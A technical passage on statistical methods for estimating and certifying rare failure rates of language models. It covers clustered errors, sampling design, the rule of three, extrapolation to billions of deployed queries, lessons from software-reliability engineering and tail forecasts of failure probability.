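The most common mistake with two-level data is to pool all m·r outputs and compute an error margin as if they were independent. With 1,000 queries, 100 samples each and ρ = 0.3, the interval is too narrow by a factor of √30.7, or about 5.5.

Mustahsan and colleagues give this formula for the standard error in their recommendations. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, the formula would give an accuracy of 22.7% ± 1.4 percentage points. Their results table reports ± 8.7 points, which is about what the variation between questions implies, so they evidently didn't use the formula there.

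Cluster-robust standard errors avoid the mistake without requiring an estimate of ρ. A cluster is a group of outcomes that may be correlated, such as all samples of one query. The method adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squares each total, and sums the squares. Deviations that share a sign within a cluster reinforce one another, while independent ones mostly cancel. When every query has r samples, the formula reduces to

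SE(μ̂) = (1/m) · √( Σ (p̂ᵢ − μ̂)² ),

where p̂ᵢ is the observed failure rate of query i. In other words, the tester averages the samples of each query first and then treats the m averages as the data.

Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions.

| Benchmark | What the questions in a cluster share | Clustered standard error | Ordinary standard error |
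|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a text passage | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| RACE-H | a text passage | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| MGSM | the same question in different languages | 1.62 | 0.86 |

DROP's standard error is three times as large when clustering is taken into account, so its 9,622 questions are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, attributes the factor of three to sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller measured it on different questions about the same passage. For repeated samples, the factor is the square root of the design effect and can be much larger than three.

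The cluster should be the largest group of outputs whose outcomes may be related. If a test set contains 26 wordings of each harmful request and 100 samples of each wording, each cluster consists of all 2,600 outputs for one request.

Whether pooling is an error also depends on what the result is meant to describe. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) considers a tester who only wants the average over a fixed benchmark of N₀ items and samples M of them. The variance due to the choice of items is then multiplied by 1 − M/N₀, so it disappears once every item is included. Only the randomness of the outputs then remains, and the ordinary formula is adequate or slightly too cautious. But the resulting interval applies only to those items, not to the queries that users will send.

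Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random error, as some testers do, because it can turn differences between outputs into differences between queries, which resampling can't reduce. If the chance of a correct answer to a true/false question is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across queries, greedy decoding turns every chance above 50% into 1 and every other chance into 0. This raises Var(p) from 1/12 to 1/4 and ρ from 1/3 to 1. Greedy decoding can also change the average score, raising it from 67% to 75% when the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. When the answer is a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, Miller recommends reading p(x) from them, which is equivalent to drawing infinitely many samples.

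Cluster-robust standard errors are still unreliable when only a few queries produce failures. If 1,000 queries to chatbot B include no bad queries, which happens 37% of the time, the estimated standard error is zero. When failures are rare, it is safer to count the queries with at least one failure and compute an exact binomial interval from that count and the total number of queries, m. This gives an interval for F(r), and its upper end is also a valid, though sometimes very loose, upper limit for μ.

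### The best number of samples per query

If new queries take no effort to obtain, sampling each one once is best for estimating μ. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a related statistic, assuming a fixed number of responses and an unlimited supply of independent prompts. But real queries often take work, since an expert may have to write each one or a technician may have to set up a software environment for an agent.

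Let c_q be the cost of a new query and c_s the cost of one sample, including the judge's work. A budget of C then pays for m = C/(c_q + r·c_s) queries. Substituting this into the variance gives

Var(μ̂) = μ(1 − μ)/C × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/r) × (c_q + r·c_s).

Multiplying out the last two brackets produces four terms. Two of them don't contain r, and the others are ρ·r·c_s, which grows with r, and (1 − ρ)·c_q/r, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

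r = √( (c_q/c_s) · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

The table gives the best whole number for several cases.

| Cost of a query relative to a sample | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 57 | 15 | 7 |

If an expert charges $5 per query and a judged sample costs 5 cents, the cost ratio is 100. With ρ = 0.3, the tester should draw about 15 samples of each query. This number doesn't have to be exact. For the same budget, drawing 30 samples per query increases the variance by only 5%, and drawing five increases it by 16%. Drawing only one multiplies the variance by 2.5, because the tester then spends nearly all the money on writing queries.

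When no more queries are available, Miller suggests increasing the number of samples per query, r, until E[p(1 − p)]/r is much smaller than Var(p), or equivalently until r is much larger than (1 − ρ)/ρ. In one of his examples, which compares two models on 198 questions, taking ten samples per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (These figures become 12.9 and 6.8 after correcting a variance that he takes as 1/9 but that works out to 1/12.) With the same number of outputs spread over 1,980 questions, one sample each, the test could detect a difference of about 4.1 points.

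Rewording the existing queries can be more useful than repeating them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed budget among questions, prompt wordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the resulting plan used all 200 available questions before adding new wordings. A plan that only added questions stopped improving once it had used all 200.

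For a fixed set of queries, the tester can also give some queries more samples than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the foundations of AI evaluation, recommends Neyman allocation, a classic survey method. Each query gets samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a query that fails with probability p. The tester estimates these standard deviations from a small first round, then uses them to allocate the remaining samples.

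This is risky for rare failures. A query with p = 1% has a 90% chance of showing no failures in a first round of ten samples. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the second round gives it no samples. Kazdan and colleagues' adaptive method avoids this by favouring such queries.

### What a test without failures certifies

The variance formulas are of little use when the judge finds no failures. The rule of three still works for a two-level design, but it applies to queries, not outputs.

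Count all r samples of one query as a single trial, which fails if any of them fails. For a random query, this happens with probability F(r). The m trials are independent, so if none of them fails, the 95% upper limit is

F(r) ≤ 3/m.

Since μ can't exceed F(r), μ ≤ 3/m. No better limit on μ is possible without an assumption about how p varies. For example, suppose a share q of queries always fails and the rest never do, so that μ = q. The test passes if none of the m queries is one that always fails, which has probability (1 − q)^m regardless of the number of samples per query.

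If the tester instead sends m·r different queries once each and finds no failures, the limit is much lower:

μ ≤ 3/(m·r)

Because F(k) is at most kμ, this test also gives F(k) ≤ 3k/(m·r). At k = r, that is 3/m, the same limit as in the two-level test. The two limits agree exactly if the tester uses the exact formulas instead of the approximations. The following limits apply to 100,000 outputs without a failure.

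| Design | μ at most | F(100) at most | F(10,000) at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 queries, 1 sample each | 0.003% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 1,000 queries, 100 samples each | 0.3% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10 queries, 10,000 samples each | 26% | 26% | 26% |

For k above r, the limits for the two-level designs come from the inequality F(k) ≤ 1 − (1 − F(r))^(k/r). Here, sampling different queries never gives a worse limit than resampling the same ones, and this is also true for the per-query rate. With τ = 1%, the first design gives an upper limit of 0.3% on Q(τ), and the second gives 0.47%. A tester who expects no failures and has plenty of queries therefore gains nothing from resampling.

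### When resampling pays

Once failures occur, repeated sampling can bound F(k) far more tightly than kμ does. Suppose a tester sends chatbot B 100,000 different queries and sees 100 failures. The 95% upper limit on μ is about 0.12%, which allows an F(100) of up to 11%. If the tester instead sends 1,000 queries 100 times each and one query fails, the upper limit on F(100) is about 0.47%, compared with a true value of 0.1%. The second test would help very little for chatbot A, because its F(100) of 9.5% is already close to 100 times μ.

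Resampling is also the only way to measure p(x) for a particular query by observation, for instance to decide whether to block it. Estimating Q(τ), rather than just bounding it, requires resampling because a single failure could come from a query that always fails or from one that fails once in 1,000 samples.

A tester can combine these aims with few extra samples by first sending as many different queries as possible, once each, and then resampling only the ones that failed. If 100 queries failed, ten more samples of each would produce 1,000 more failures with chatbot B and about one with chatbot A. The second round uses 1% as many samples as the first and shows what share of the failures users encounter comes from queries that fail repeatedly. It misses queries that can fail but didn't in the first round.

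When no new queries are available, resampling the existing ones is often the only option. The results then describe those queries well, but resampling does not change the 3/m limit on any claim about new queries.

### Bayesian estimates for individual queries

With a handful of samples per query, the observed rate p̂ is a crude estimate of p. Bayesian methods replace it with a probability distribution over the possible values of p. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, extend the 2025 paper by Longjohn and colleagues in this way. They give each query a Beta(a, b) distribution before the test, the "prior". After c failures in r samples it becomes

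Beta(a + c, b + r − c),

the "posterior". Drawing a value of p for every query from its posterior, and repeating this many times, gives a distribution for any summary of the benchmark, such as the average, the worst query or the number of queries above a threshold.

They applied it to four benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 80 prompts on which a judge chose between the answers of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.
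- JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini.
- ALFWorld, with 15 simulated household tasks for GPT-5.4 mini.
- GAIA, with 27 web-search questions for GPT-5.4 nano.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini won 41 of the 80 prompts in a single run, nearly an even split. Repeated runs showed that it had a better than 75% chance of winning on 23 prompts, and that its rival had the same advantage on about 20 others. On JailbreakBench, the model refused most requests reliably, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. On ALFWorld, the agent failed four tasks with greedy decoding but completed two of them in at least 10 of 15 sampled runs.

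On GAIA, a single run passed 17 of the 27 questions, while only about 6 questions had a success probability above 90%. Kher and colleagues conclude that a single run overstates reliability, but most of the gap between 17 and 6 comes from the 90% threshold. The 17 passes estimate the average success rate, not the number of questions above that threshold, and the posterior for that average was centred on 54%, or between 14 and 15 questions.

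Their method can also choose which query to sample next by calculating, after every output, which query's next result would most reduce the uncertainty about the number of queries above the threshold. This reached the same accuracy as sampling all queries equally with 43–44% fewer outputs on the two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. They measured accuracy against the posterior from all the outputs collected, since the true probabilities are unknown.

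On JailbreakBench there was no saving at a threshold of 95% refusals, because nearly every request had a refusal rate close to or above the threshold. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 samples without a failure to show that a request fails less than 5% of the time, and most of the 100 requests needed this check. At thresholds of 80% or lower, about 14 samples are enough to clear a safe request, and the savings were 54–84%. For a failure threshold of 0.1%, each safe query would need about 3,000 samples, so choosing the order cleverly could save very little on a well-trained model.

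The model treats the queries as independent, so a result for one query doesn't change the estimate for any other. For rare failures this can produce badly wrong averages. Suppose a tester starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), for each of 100 queries and finds no failures in 100 samples of each. Each query's posterior then has a mean of 1/102, and the posterior for the average failure rate lies mostly between about 0.8% and 1.2%, even though all 10,000 outputs passed.

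A hierarchical model reduces this problem by estimating a and b from all the queries together, much like the beta-binomial fit used to predict F(k). If the fit gives Beta(0.3, 29.7), a query with no failures in ten samples gets an estimate of 0.3/40, or 0.75%, compared with 8.3% under the uniform prior. Kher and colleagues leave hierarchical models to future work, along with estimates that extend beyond the benchmark's queries. If there are no failures on any query, the results contain little information about a and b, and even a hierarchical model's estimate depends mostly on the tester's assumptions about them.

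### Are three samples enough?

Two studies recommend about three samples per prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different kinds of response across runs.

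Larsen tested how many samples a tester needs by drawing smaller sets from the 20 responses and comparing each set's most common label with the most common label among all 20. The two labels matched 92.4% of the time with one sample, 95.0% with three, and 97.8% with ten. He recommends at least three samples for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of its outputs was harmful. They sampled one to five outputs per prompt from small models, including DistilGPT2 and two Qwen models. Each additional output raised the success rate, but by less than the one before. They concluded that about three outputs reveal most of the observable vulnerability.

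Neither result shows that three samples can find rare failures. Larsen's measure is the majority label, so the correct label for a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in ten is "refuse", and three samples that miss the harmful answer count as a success. More samples would make the label "refuse" even more likely for this prompt.

Luo and Gowda count single failures, but slowing growth in F(k) is not evidence that few failures remain. Going from k to k + 1 samples raises F(k) by E[p(1 − p)^k], which shrinks as k grows for every model. If every prompt had p = 1%, three samples per prompt would reveal 61% of the failing prompts that five would reveal, but only 3% of those that 500 would reveal. Their study also judged outputs with simple rules, and only four outputs from their Gemma model counted as successful attacks at three samples per prompt. They acknowledge that estimates become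 unstable when harmful outputs are this rare.

The chance that all r samples miss a failure is (1 − p)^r.

| Failure probability of the query | Missed by 3 samples | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Three samples per query are reasonable for estimating μ when a new query costs about ten times as much as a sample and ρ is about 0.5. They also reveal many of the queries on which a model's outputs are split fairly evenly between different answers. Seeing at least one failure on a particular query with 95% probability takes about 3/p samples, where p is the query's failure probability, so a query that fails 1% of the time needs about 300.

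## From a certified per-sample rate to billions of deployed queries

If a tester sends 10,000 different queries once each and finds no failures, the per-sample rate μ is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. How many failures that allows after release depends on how many queries users send. In July 2025, OpenAI told Axios that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from one billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. At that volume, a rate of 0.03% means

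2.5 billion × 0.0003 = 750,000

failures a day. The true number could be much lower, or even zero, but a clean test of 10,000 queries can't rule out 750,000.

A CNBC report from August 2025, quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, put the figure at more than three billion messages a day, which would raise the limit to 900,000 failures. Traffic has probably grown since then. In July 2026, OpenAI said its models had more than one billion active users, according to CTV News, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Neither source gives a new daily total, so the examples below use 2.5 billion messages a day.

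We can also start from an acceptable number of failures and work out how large the test must be. If N queries arrive in a day and the expected number of failures should be at most c, then μ must be at most c/N. By the rule of three, certifying this takes

n = 3N/c

tests without a failure. For one expected failure a day, that is 7.5 billion tests, or three days of ChatGPT's traffic. For one expected failure a year, it is three years of traffic.

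### Expected failures, the chance of any failure, and confidence

The expected number of failures among N queries is Nμ. The chance of at least one failure, if the queries are independent, is

1 − (1 − μ)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nμ).

The expected number of harmful outputs, Nμ, and the probability of at least one, 1 − (1 − μ)^N, are nearly equal when Nμ is small, but not when it is close to one. Angell and colleagues give an example with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm for each. They correctly say that this produces one harmful output a day on average, but they also write that 1 − (1 − μ)^N is approximately 1, when it is about 0.63. There would be no harmful output on 37% of days and two or more on 26%.

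The table shows what different clean tests certify, at 95% confidence, for 2.5 billion queries a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on μ | Expected failures a day, at most | Chance of any failure in a day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 750,000 | practically 100% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 25 | practically 100% |
| 7.5 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 150 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.05 | 5% |

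To show that a day will probably pass without a failure, a tester needs about 60 times as many failure-free tests as there are queries in that day.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the chance that tomorrow will bring no more than 750,000 failures. If the true rate μ is 0.02%, tomorrow will almost certainly bring between 498,000 and 502,000 failures. If it is 0.05%, there will be about 1.25 million, and the tester was unlucky, because 10,000 tests at that rate all pass only 0.7% of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty about tomorrow's count comes from not knowing μ.

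Requiring a higher confidence level doesn't make the model safer either. At 99% confidence, the same 10,000 tests give an upper limit of 0.046% on the failure rate, or up to 1.15 million failures a day.

### Fresh queries: only the average matters

The chance of any failure depends on μ but not on the spread of p(x) between queries, as long as every query is an independent draw from the same distribution.

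To prove it, take one random query. If it turns out to be x, its output passes with probability 1 − p(x). Averaging over the possible queries gives

P(pass) = E[1 − p(x)] = 1 − μ.

Since the N queries and their outputs are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − μ)^N. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and μ, however much the failure rate varies between queries. The tester doesn't need to know whether the model resembles chatbot A, which fails 0.1% of the time on every query, or chatbot B, which always fails on one query in 1,000.

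The spread matters again once we know which queries arrived. For a particular list of queries x₁ to x_N, the chance of any failure is

1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) ⋯ (1 − p(x_N)),

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. With 1,000 queries to chatbot A, it is 63% for every list. With chatbot B, it is 100% for the 63% of lists that contain a bad query and zero for the others. The average over lists is the same for both.

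### Repeated queries: the same total, in bursts

Some real queries repeat earlier ones or share text with them. Thousands of students may paste in the same exam question, and an app may send the same hidden instructions with every request.

Suppose the N queries consist of G different ones, each sent g times. Every query still fails with probability μ on average, so the expected number of failures is still Nμ. But the chance of any failure is now

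1 − (1 − F(g))^G,

where F(g) is the at-least-once rate for g samples. Because F(g) ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^g, this is never higher than the chance for fresh queries. If the expected count stays the same and failures occur on fewer days, there must be more of them on the days when they do occur.

The table uses a million queries a day and a μ of one in a million, so every row has one expected failure a day.

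| Traffic and distribution of failures | Days with any failure | Average number of failures on such a day |
|---|---|---|
| All queries fresh, any distribution | 63% | 1.6 |
| Each query sent 1,000 times, all equally likely to fail | 63% | 1.6 |
| Each query sent 1,000 times, 1 in 100,000 fails 10% of the time | 1% | 100 |
| Each query sent 1,000 times, 1 in a million always fails | 0.1% | 1,000 |

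The variance of the daily count is the variance for fresh queries multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (g − 1)ρ, which is 1,000 in the last row.

Bursts can make a bad model look safe for a long time. In the last row, a month passes without a failure 97% of the time. An operator who applies the rule of three to those 30 million clean queries gets an upper limit of one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate. Only 30,000 of the month's queries were independent, so the valid limit is 3/30,000, or 0.01%. Failures in a burst are easier to notice than isolated ones, however.

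Near-identical queries fall between exact repeats and independent queries. Rewording a question can greatly change p(x), but the operator can't assume that the versions are independent, so the safe choice is to count them all as one query.

### A prediction for the next N queries

To get a probability for what will happen after release, we need a prior distribution for μ. The standard example is the uniform prior, under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the distribution of μ has density (n + 1)(1 − μ)^n. The chance that the next N queries also pass is the average of (1 − μ)^N over this distribution:

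∫ (1 − μ)^N · (n + 1)(1 − μ)^n dμ = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

After 10,000 tests without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 queries will all pass too. The chance that the next 2.5 billion all pass is about one in 250,000.

These numbers depend heavily on the prior. The uniform prior gives a chance of only one in 2.5 billion that μ is below one in 2.5 billion, so it practically rules out a very reliable model before the test begins. A Beta(a, b) prior with a below 1 gives more weight to small rates, and the chance that the next N queries pass becomes approximately

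((n + b)/(n + N + b))^a.

(This distribution describes uncertainty about the single number μ, while the Beta distributions used to predict F(k) describe differences between queries.)

| Prior | Next 10,000 queries all pass | Next 2.5 billion all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.0004% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 71% | 0.2% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 93% | 29% |
| 50% chance that μ is exactly zero, otherwise uniform | 99.995% | 99.99% |

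All four rows use the same 10,000 clean tests. For 2.5 billion queries, the predicted probability ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, so it mostly reflects what the tester believed before testing.

The last prior can make sense for a short conventional program, which might contain no errors at all. It doesn't suit a language model that samples from its full vocabulary, because nearly every query then has some chance of failure. A 50% belief that μ is below 10^−15 would give almost the same prediction, but the tester would have to justify that belief with something other than the 10,000 tests.

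### Failure per demand and failure per hour

Safety engineers dealt with very small failure rates long before chatbots existed, and they use different measures for different systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends the probability of failure on demand for a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and a rate of failures over time for a system that constantly controls something dangerous. The international safety standard IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction. According to *Against Software Reliability?*, it models rare demands as a series of coin flips and frequent or continuous ones as a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant average rate per hour.

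The per-sample rate μ is a failure rate per demand, so a system that receives K demands an hour is expected to fail Kμ times an hour. The following systems all fail on one demand in 10,000.

| System | Demands | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown system | 1 a year | 10,000 years |
| Chatbot, as seen by one user | 10 a day | 2.7 years |
| Agent that calls a model every ten seconds | 360 an hour | 28 hours |
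| ChatGPT in mid-2025, all users together | 29,000 a second | a third of a second |

The last row uses the traffic figure from United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one in 10,000 is also the lowest failure rate that UK nuclear guidelines allowed designers to assume for safety-critical software. That rate can be good enough for a shutdown system because emergencies are rare.

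A limit on failures over a period of operation can imply a much stricter limit per input when the system handles many inputs. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, give the example of a flight-control computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^−9. It processes ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per flight, so the limit for each input is about 2.8 × 10^−15.

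### The argument that testing can't certify ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini discuss the aviation requirement of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per flying hour. They note that this isn't too strict for a whole fleet, because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they argue that testing cannot confirm that a complex program meets the requirement.

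Their calculation is the continuous version of the Bayesian prediction above. If a tester starts with no useful prior belief and the program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failing for some time has a 50% chance of running for that long again before it fails. To expect a median of a billion hours before the first failure, a tester would have to watch the system run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

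Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion without a prior. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10^−9, the mean time to failure is ten billion hours. With ten copies of the system running in parallel, the first failure would come after about 114,000 years on average. With 10,000 copies it would come after 114 years, but they say such systems are rarely cheap enough to run more than ten.

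Fixing errors as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the errors that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that cause rare ones. After 40 failures in one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in six experimental programs to the reliability that aviation needs. Finding the last error that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

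Both calculations assume that testing happens at roughly the speed of normal use. Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

Large chatbots are another exception, because their operators already run many copies at once. A company that can answer 2.5 billion queries a day could run 7.5 billion tests in three days if it used all its capacity, or over a few months if it used a small part of it. If each test cost one cent, including judging, the total would be $75 million.

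Judging the outputs is the harder problem. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and about whatever decides which results are correct then become more important. A judge that wrongly flags 0.002% of safe outputs would flag 150,000 of the 7.5 billion, and people would have to check them all. If the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

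Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit in their 1993 paper depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. They deny having set a fixed limit, though later writers often cite the paper for one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

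### Evidence from earlier systems and from the design

If direct testing isn't enough, developers can add evidence from earlier products. Suppose a company has used the same development method for ten systems and all of them were reliable enough. With a uniform prior on the method's success rate, the chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. The remaining 8% chance that it won't be is far too high for an aircraft. The calculation also depends on the new system resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. The same objection applies to a new language model with different training data or new abilities.

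A strong prior can make up for a short test, but then the test contributes very little. In one example, a program must have a median time to first failure of a million hours, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. Before any testing, one prior that leads to the required conclusion gives the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises this to 50%.

Another approach is to combine several imperfect safeguards. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, the chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. If the failures are not independent, it could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour.

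Experiments have contradicted the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

An output filter for a chatbot has the same weakness. Let q(x) be the chance that the filter misses a failure on query x. The rate of failures that reach users is then

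E[p(x) · q(x)] = μ · E[q(x)] + Cov(p(x), q(x)).

If the model fails once in 100,000 samples, the filter misses one failure in 10,000, and neither rate varies between queries, the combined rate is one in a billion. But suppose that one query in 10,000 is of a kind the filter never recognises, and that all the model's failures occur on those queries. Then the filter stops none of the failures, and the combined rate is one in 100,000. Testing the model and the filter separately can't reveal this difference, because their average rates can be the same in both cases.

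### Staged release

Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article also mentions setting looser requirements early in a system's operational life. The decision to release then becomes an open judgment about acceptable risk, rather than a claim that the technical evidence can't support. Operators can limit that risk by releasing a model to a few users first and adding more only while monitoring finds no failures.

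Suppose each stage handles as many queries as all the earlier tests and stages combined, and the operator checks the results when the stage ends. If S queries have already come before, the next stage has Sμ expected failures. But the operator only reaches it if all S queries passed, which happens with probability (1 − μ)^S. The stage therefore adds

Sμ · (1 − μ)^S ≈ Sμ · e^(−Sμ)

to the expected total. This is never more than about 0.37. Adding up all the stages gives at most about 1.4 expected failures before the operator stops, whatever μ is. For a model that fails once in a million samples, an immediate full release would produce 2,500 failures on the first day.

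It takes 18 such doublings to get from 10,000 clean tests to more than 2.5 billion queries. The calculation also assumes that fresh queries arrive throughout and that monitoring catches every failure. Missed failures let the release continue when it should stop, and repeated queries can produce a burst of failures within a single stage. An expected total of 1.4 failures is still too many if one failure would be a catastrophe.

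When a failure appears, the operator will want to fix the model and continue. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce new errors, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. Unless the operator has separate evidence that the change is harmless, the count of clean queries should restart from zero.

### Conditions for applying the result after release

All these calculations assume that deployment differs from the test only in the number of queries, so the queries must come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assume this in their forecasts and suggest using data from a trial release, though they note that these data can't account for changes over time. OpenAI, for example, found that users had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task six months after signing up.

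If the mix of queries changes after testing but no query becomes more than W times as common, the new per-sample failure rate is at most Wμ. With W = 10, an upper limit of 0.03% becomes 0.3%. Entirely new kinds of query are more dangerous because the test contains no information about them. If they make up a share s of the traffic, they can add up to s to the failure rate. Suppose 7.5 billion failure-free tests have certified at most one expected failure a day. If one query in a million is of a new kind, that limit rises to about 2,500 a day.

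Replaying logged conversations doesn't fully solve this problem, even if the users stay the same. The logs contain the old model's replies, and people would have responded differently to the new model. Only the opening messages avoid this, and even they may change as people learn what the new model can do.

The model and its settings must also stay the same, but a provider may retrain the model or change its system prompt, temperature or output filter several times in the months after a test.

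Finally, the limit applies only to failures that the judge would have counted in the test. A limit of 750,000 harmful answers a day doesn't cover answers that are wrong but harmless, or harmful answers that the judge would have passed. If the judge catches a fraction t of failures, regardless of their type, the limit on the true rate is the certified limit divided by t. With t = 90%, the limit rises from 750,000 failures a day to about 833,000.

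## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe

Certifying that a model fails less than once in a billion samples takes about three billion tests without a failure. Several research groups have tried to estimate such small probabilities from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Their methods use more information than a count of failures, such as the probability of each output under the model, but they need extra assumptions.

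A failure can be rare because very few queries can produce it, or because the queries that can produce it rarely do. The three models in the table all have a per-sample failure rate μ of one in a million.

| Queries that can fail | Failure probability of those queries |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 100% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| All | One in a million |

Drawing more samples of the same queries is useless for the model in the first row, but for the model in the last row it is as informative as trying new queries. Jones and colleagues developed a method for rare queries, and Angell and colleagues developed one for rare outputs.

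### Three measures of risk after release

Jones and colleagues measure p(x) for a small set of test queries and predict what a much larger set will contain. They define three measures of risk for N deployed queries, x₁ to x_N:

- The worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among them, max p(x_i).
- The behaviour frequency is their name for the per-query rate Q(τ).
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one output.

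Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ widely. If 10,000 queries each have a failure probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency at τ = 10% is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Let p_N be the failure probability that one query in N exceeds, so that Q(p_N) = 1/N. For N up to the number of test queries, m, a tester can read p_N off the test results. For larger N it has to be a forecast, and Jones and colleagues make it in five steps:

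1. Measure p(x) for each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each value to a score, s = −ln(−ln p).
3. Rank the scores. The i-th highest score gets the share i/m, which estimates how many queries score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share against the score, using only the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/N and convert the score there back to a probability.

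The score is about −3.0 for a probability of one in a billion, −1.5 for 1%, 0.4 for 50% and 2.3 for 90%. It can be any real number, so every point on the extended line corresponds to a valid probability.

Writing S(s) for the share of queries that score above s, the fitted line is

ln S(s) = a·s + b,

where a is negative. At a share of 1/N, the left side is −ln N. Solving for the score gives

s_N = −(ln N + b)/a,

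and the forecast is p_N = exp(−exp(−s_N)). The paper prints ln N − b in the bracket instead of ln N + b, which doesn't follow from its own previous line and is probably a misprint.

Combining the two formulas shows how the forecast grows:

−ln p_N = e^(b/a) · N^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −ln p_N falls as a power of N. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest p(x) is 0.01%, the tenth highest is 0.0001%, and the fitted line passes through both points. Then −ln p_N falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as N grows from 100 to 1,000, and by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in N.

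| Number of queries N | p_N | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

In this example, a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99% at N = 1,000, where the test result was 0.01%.

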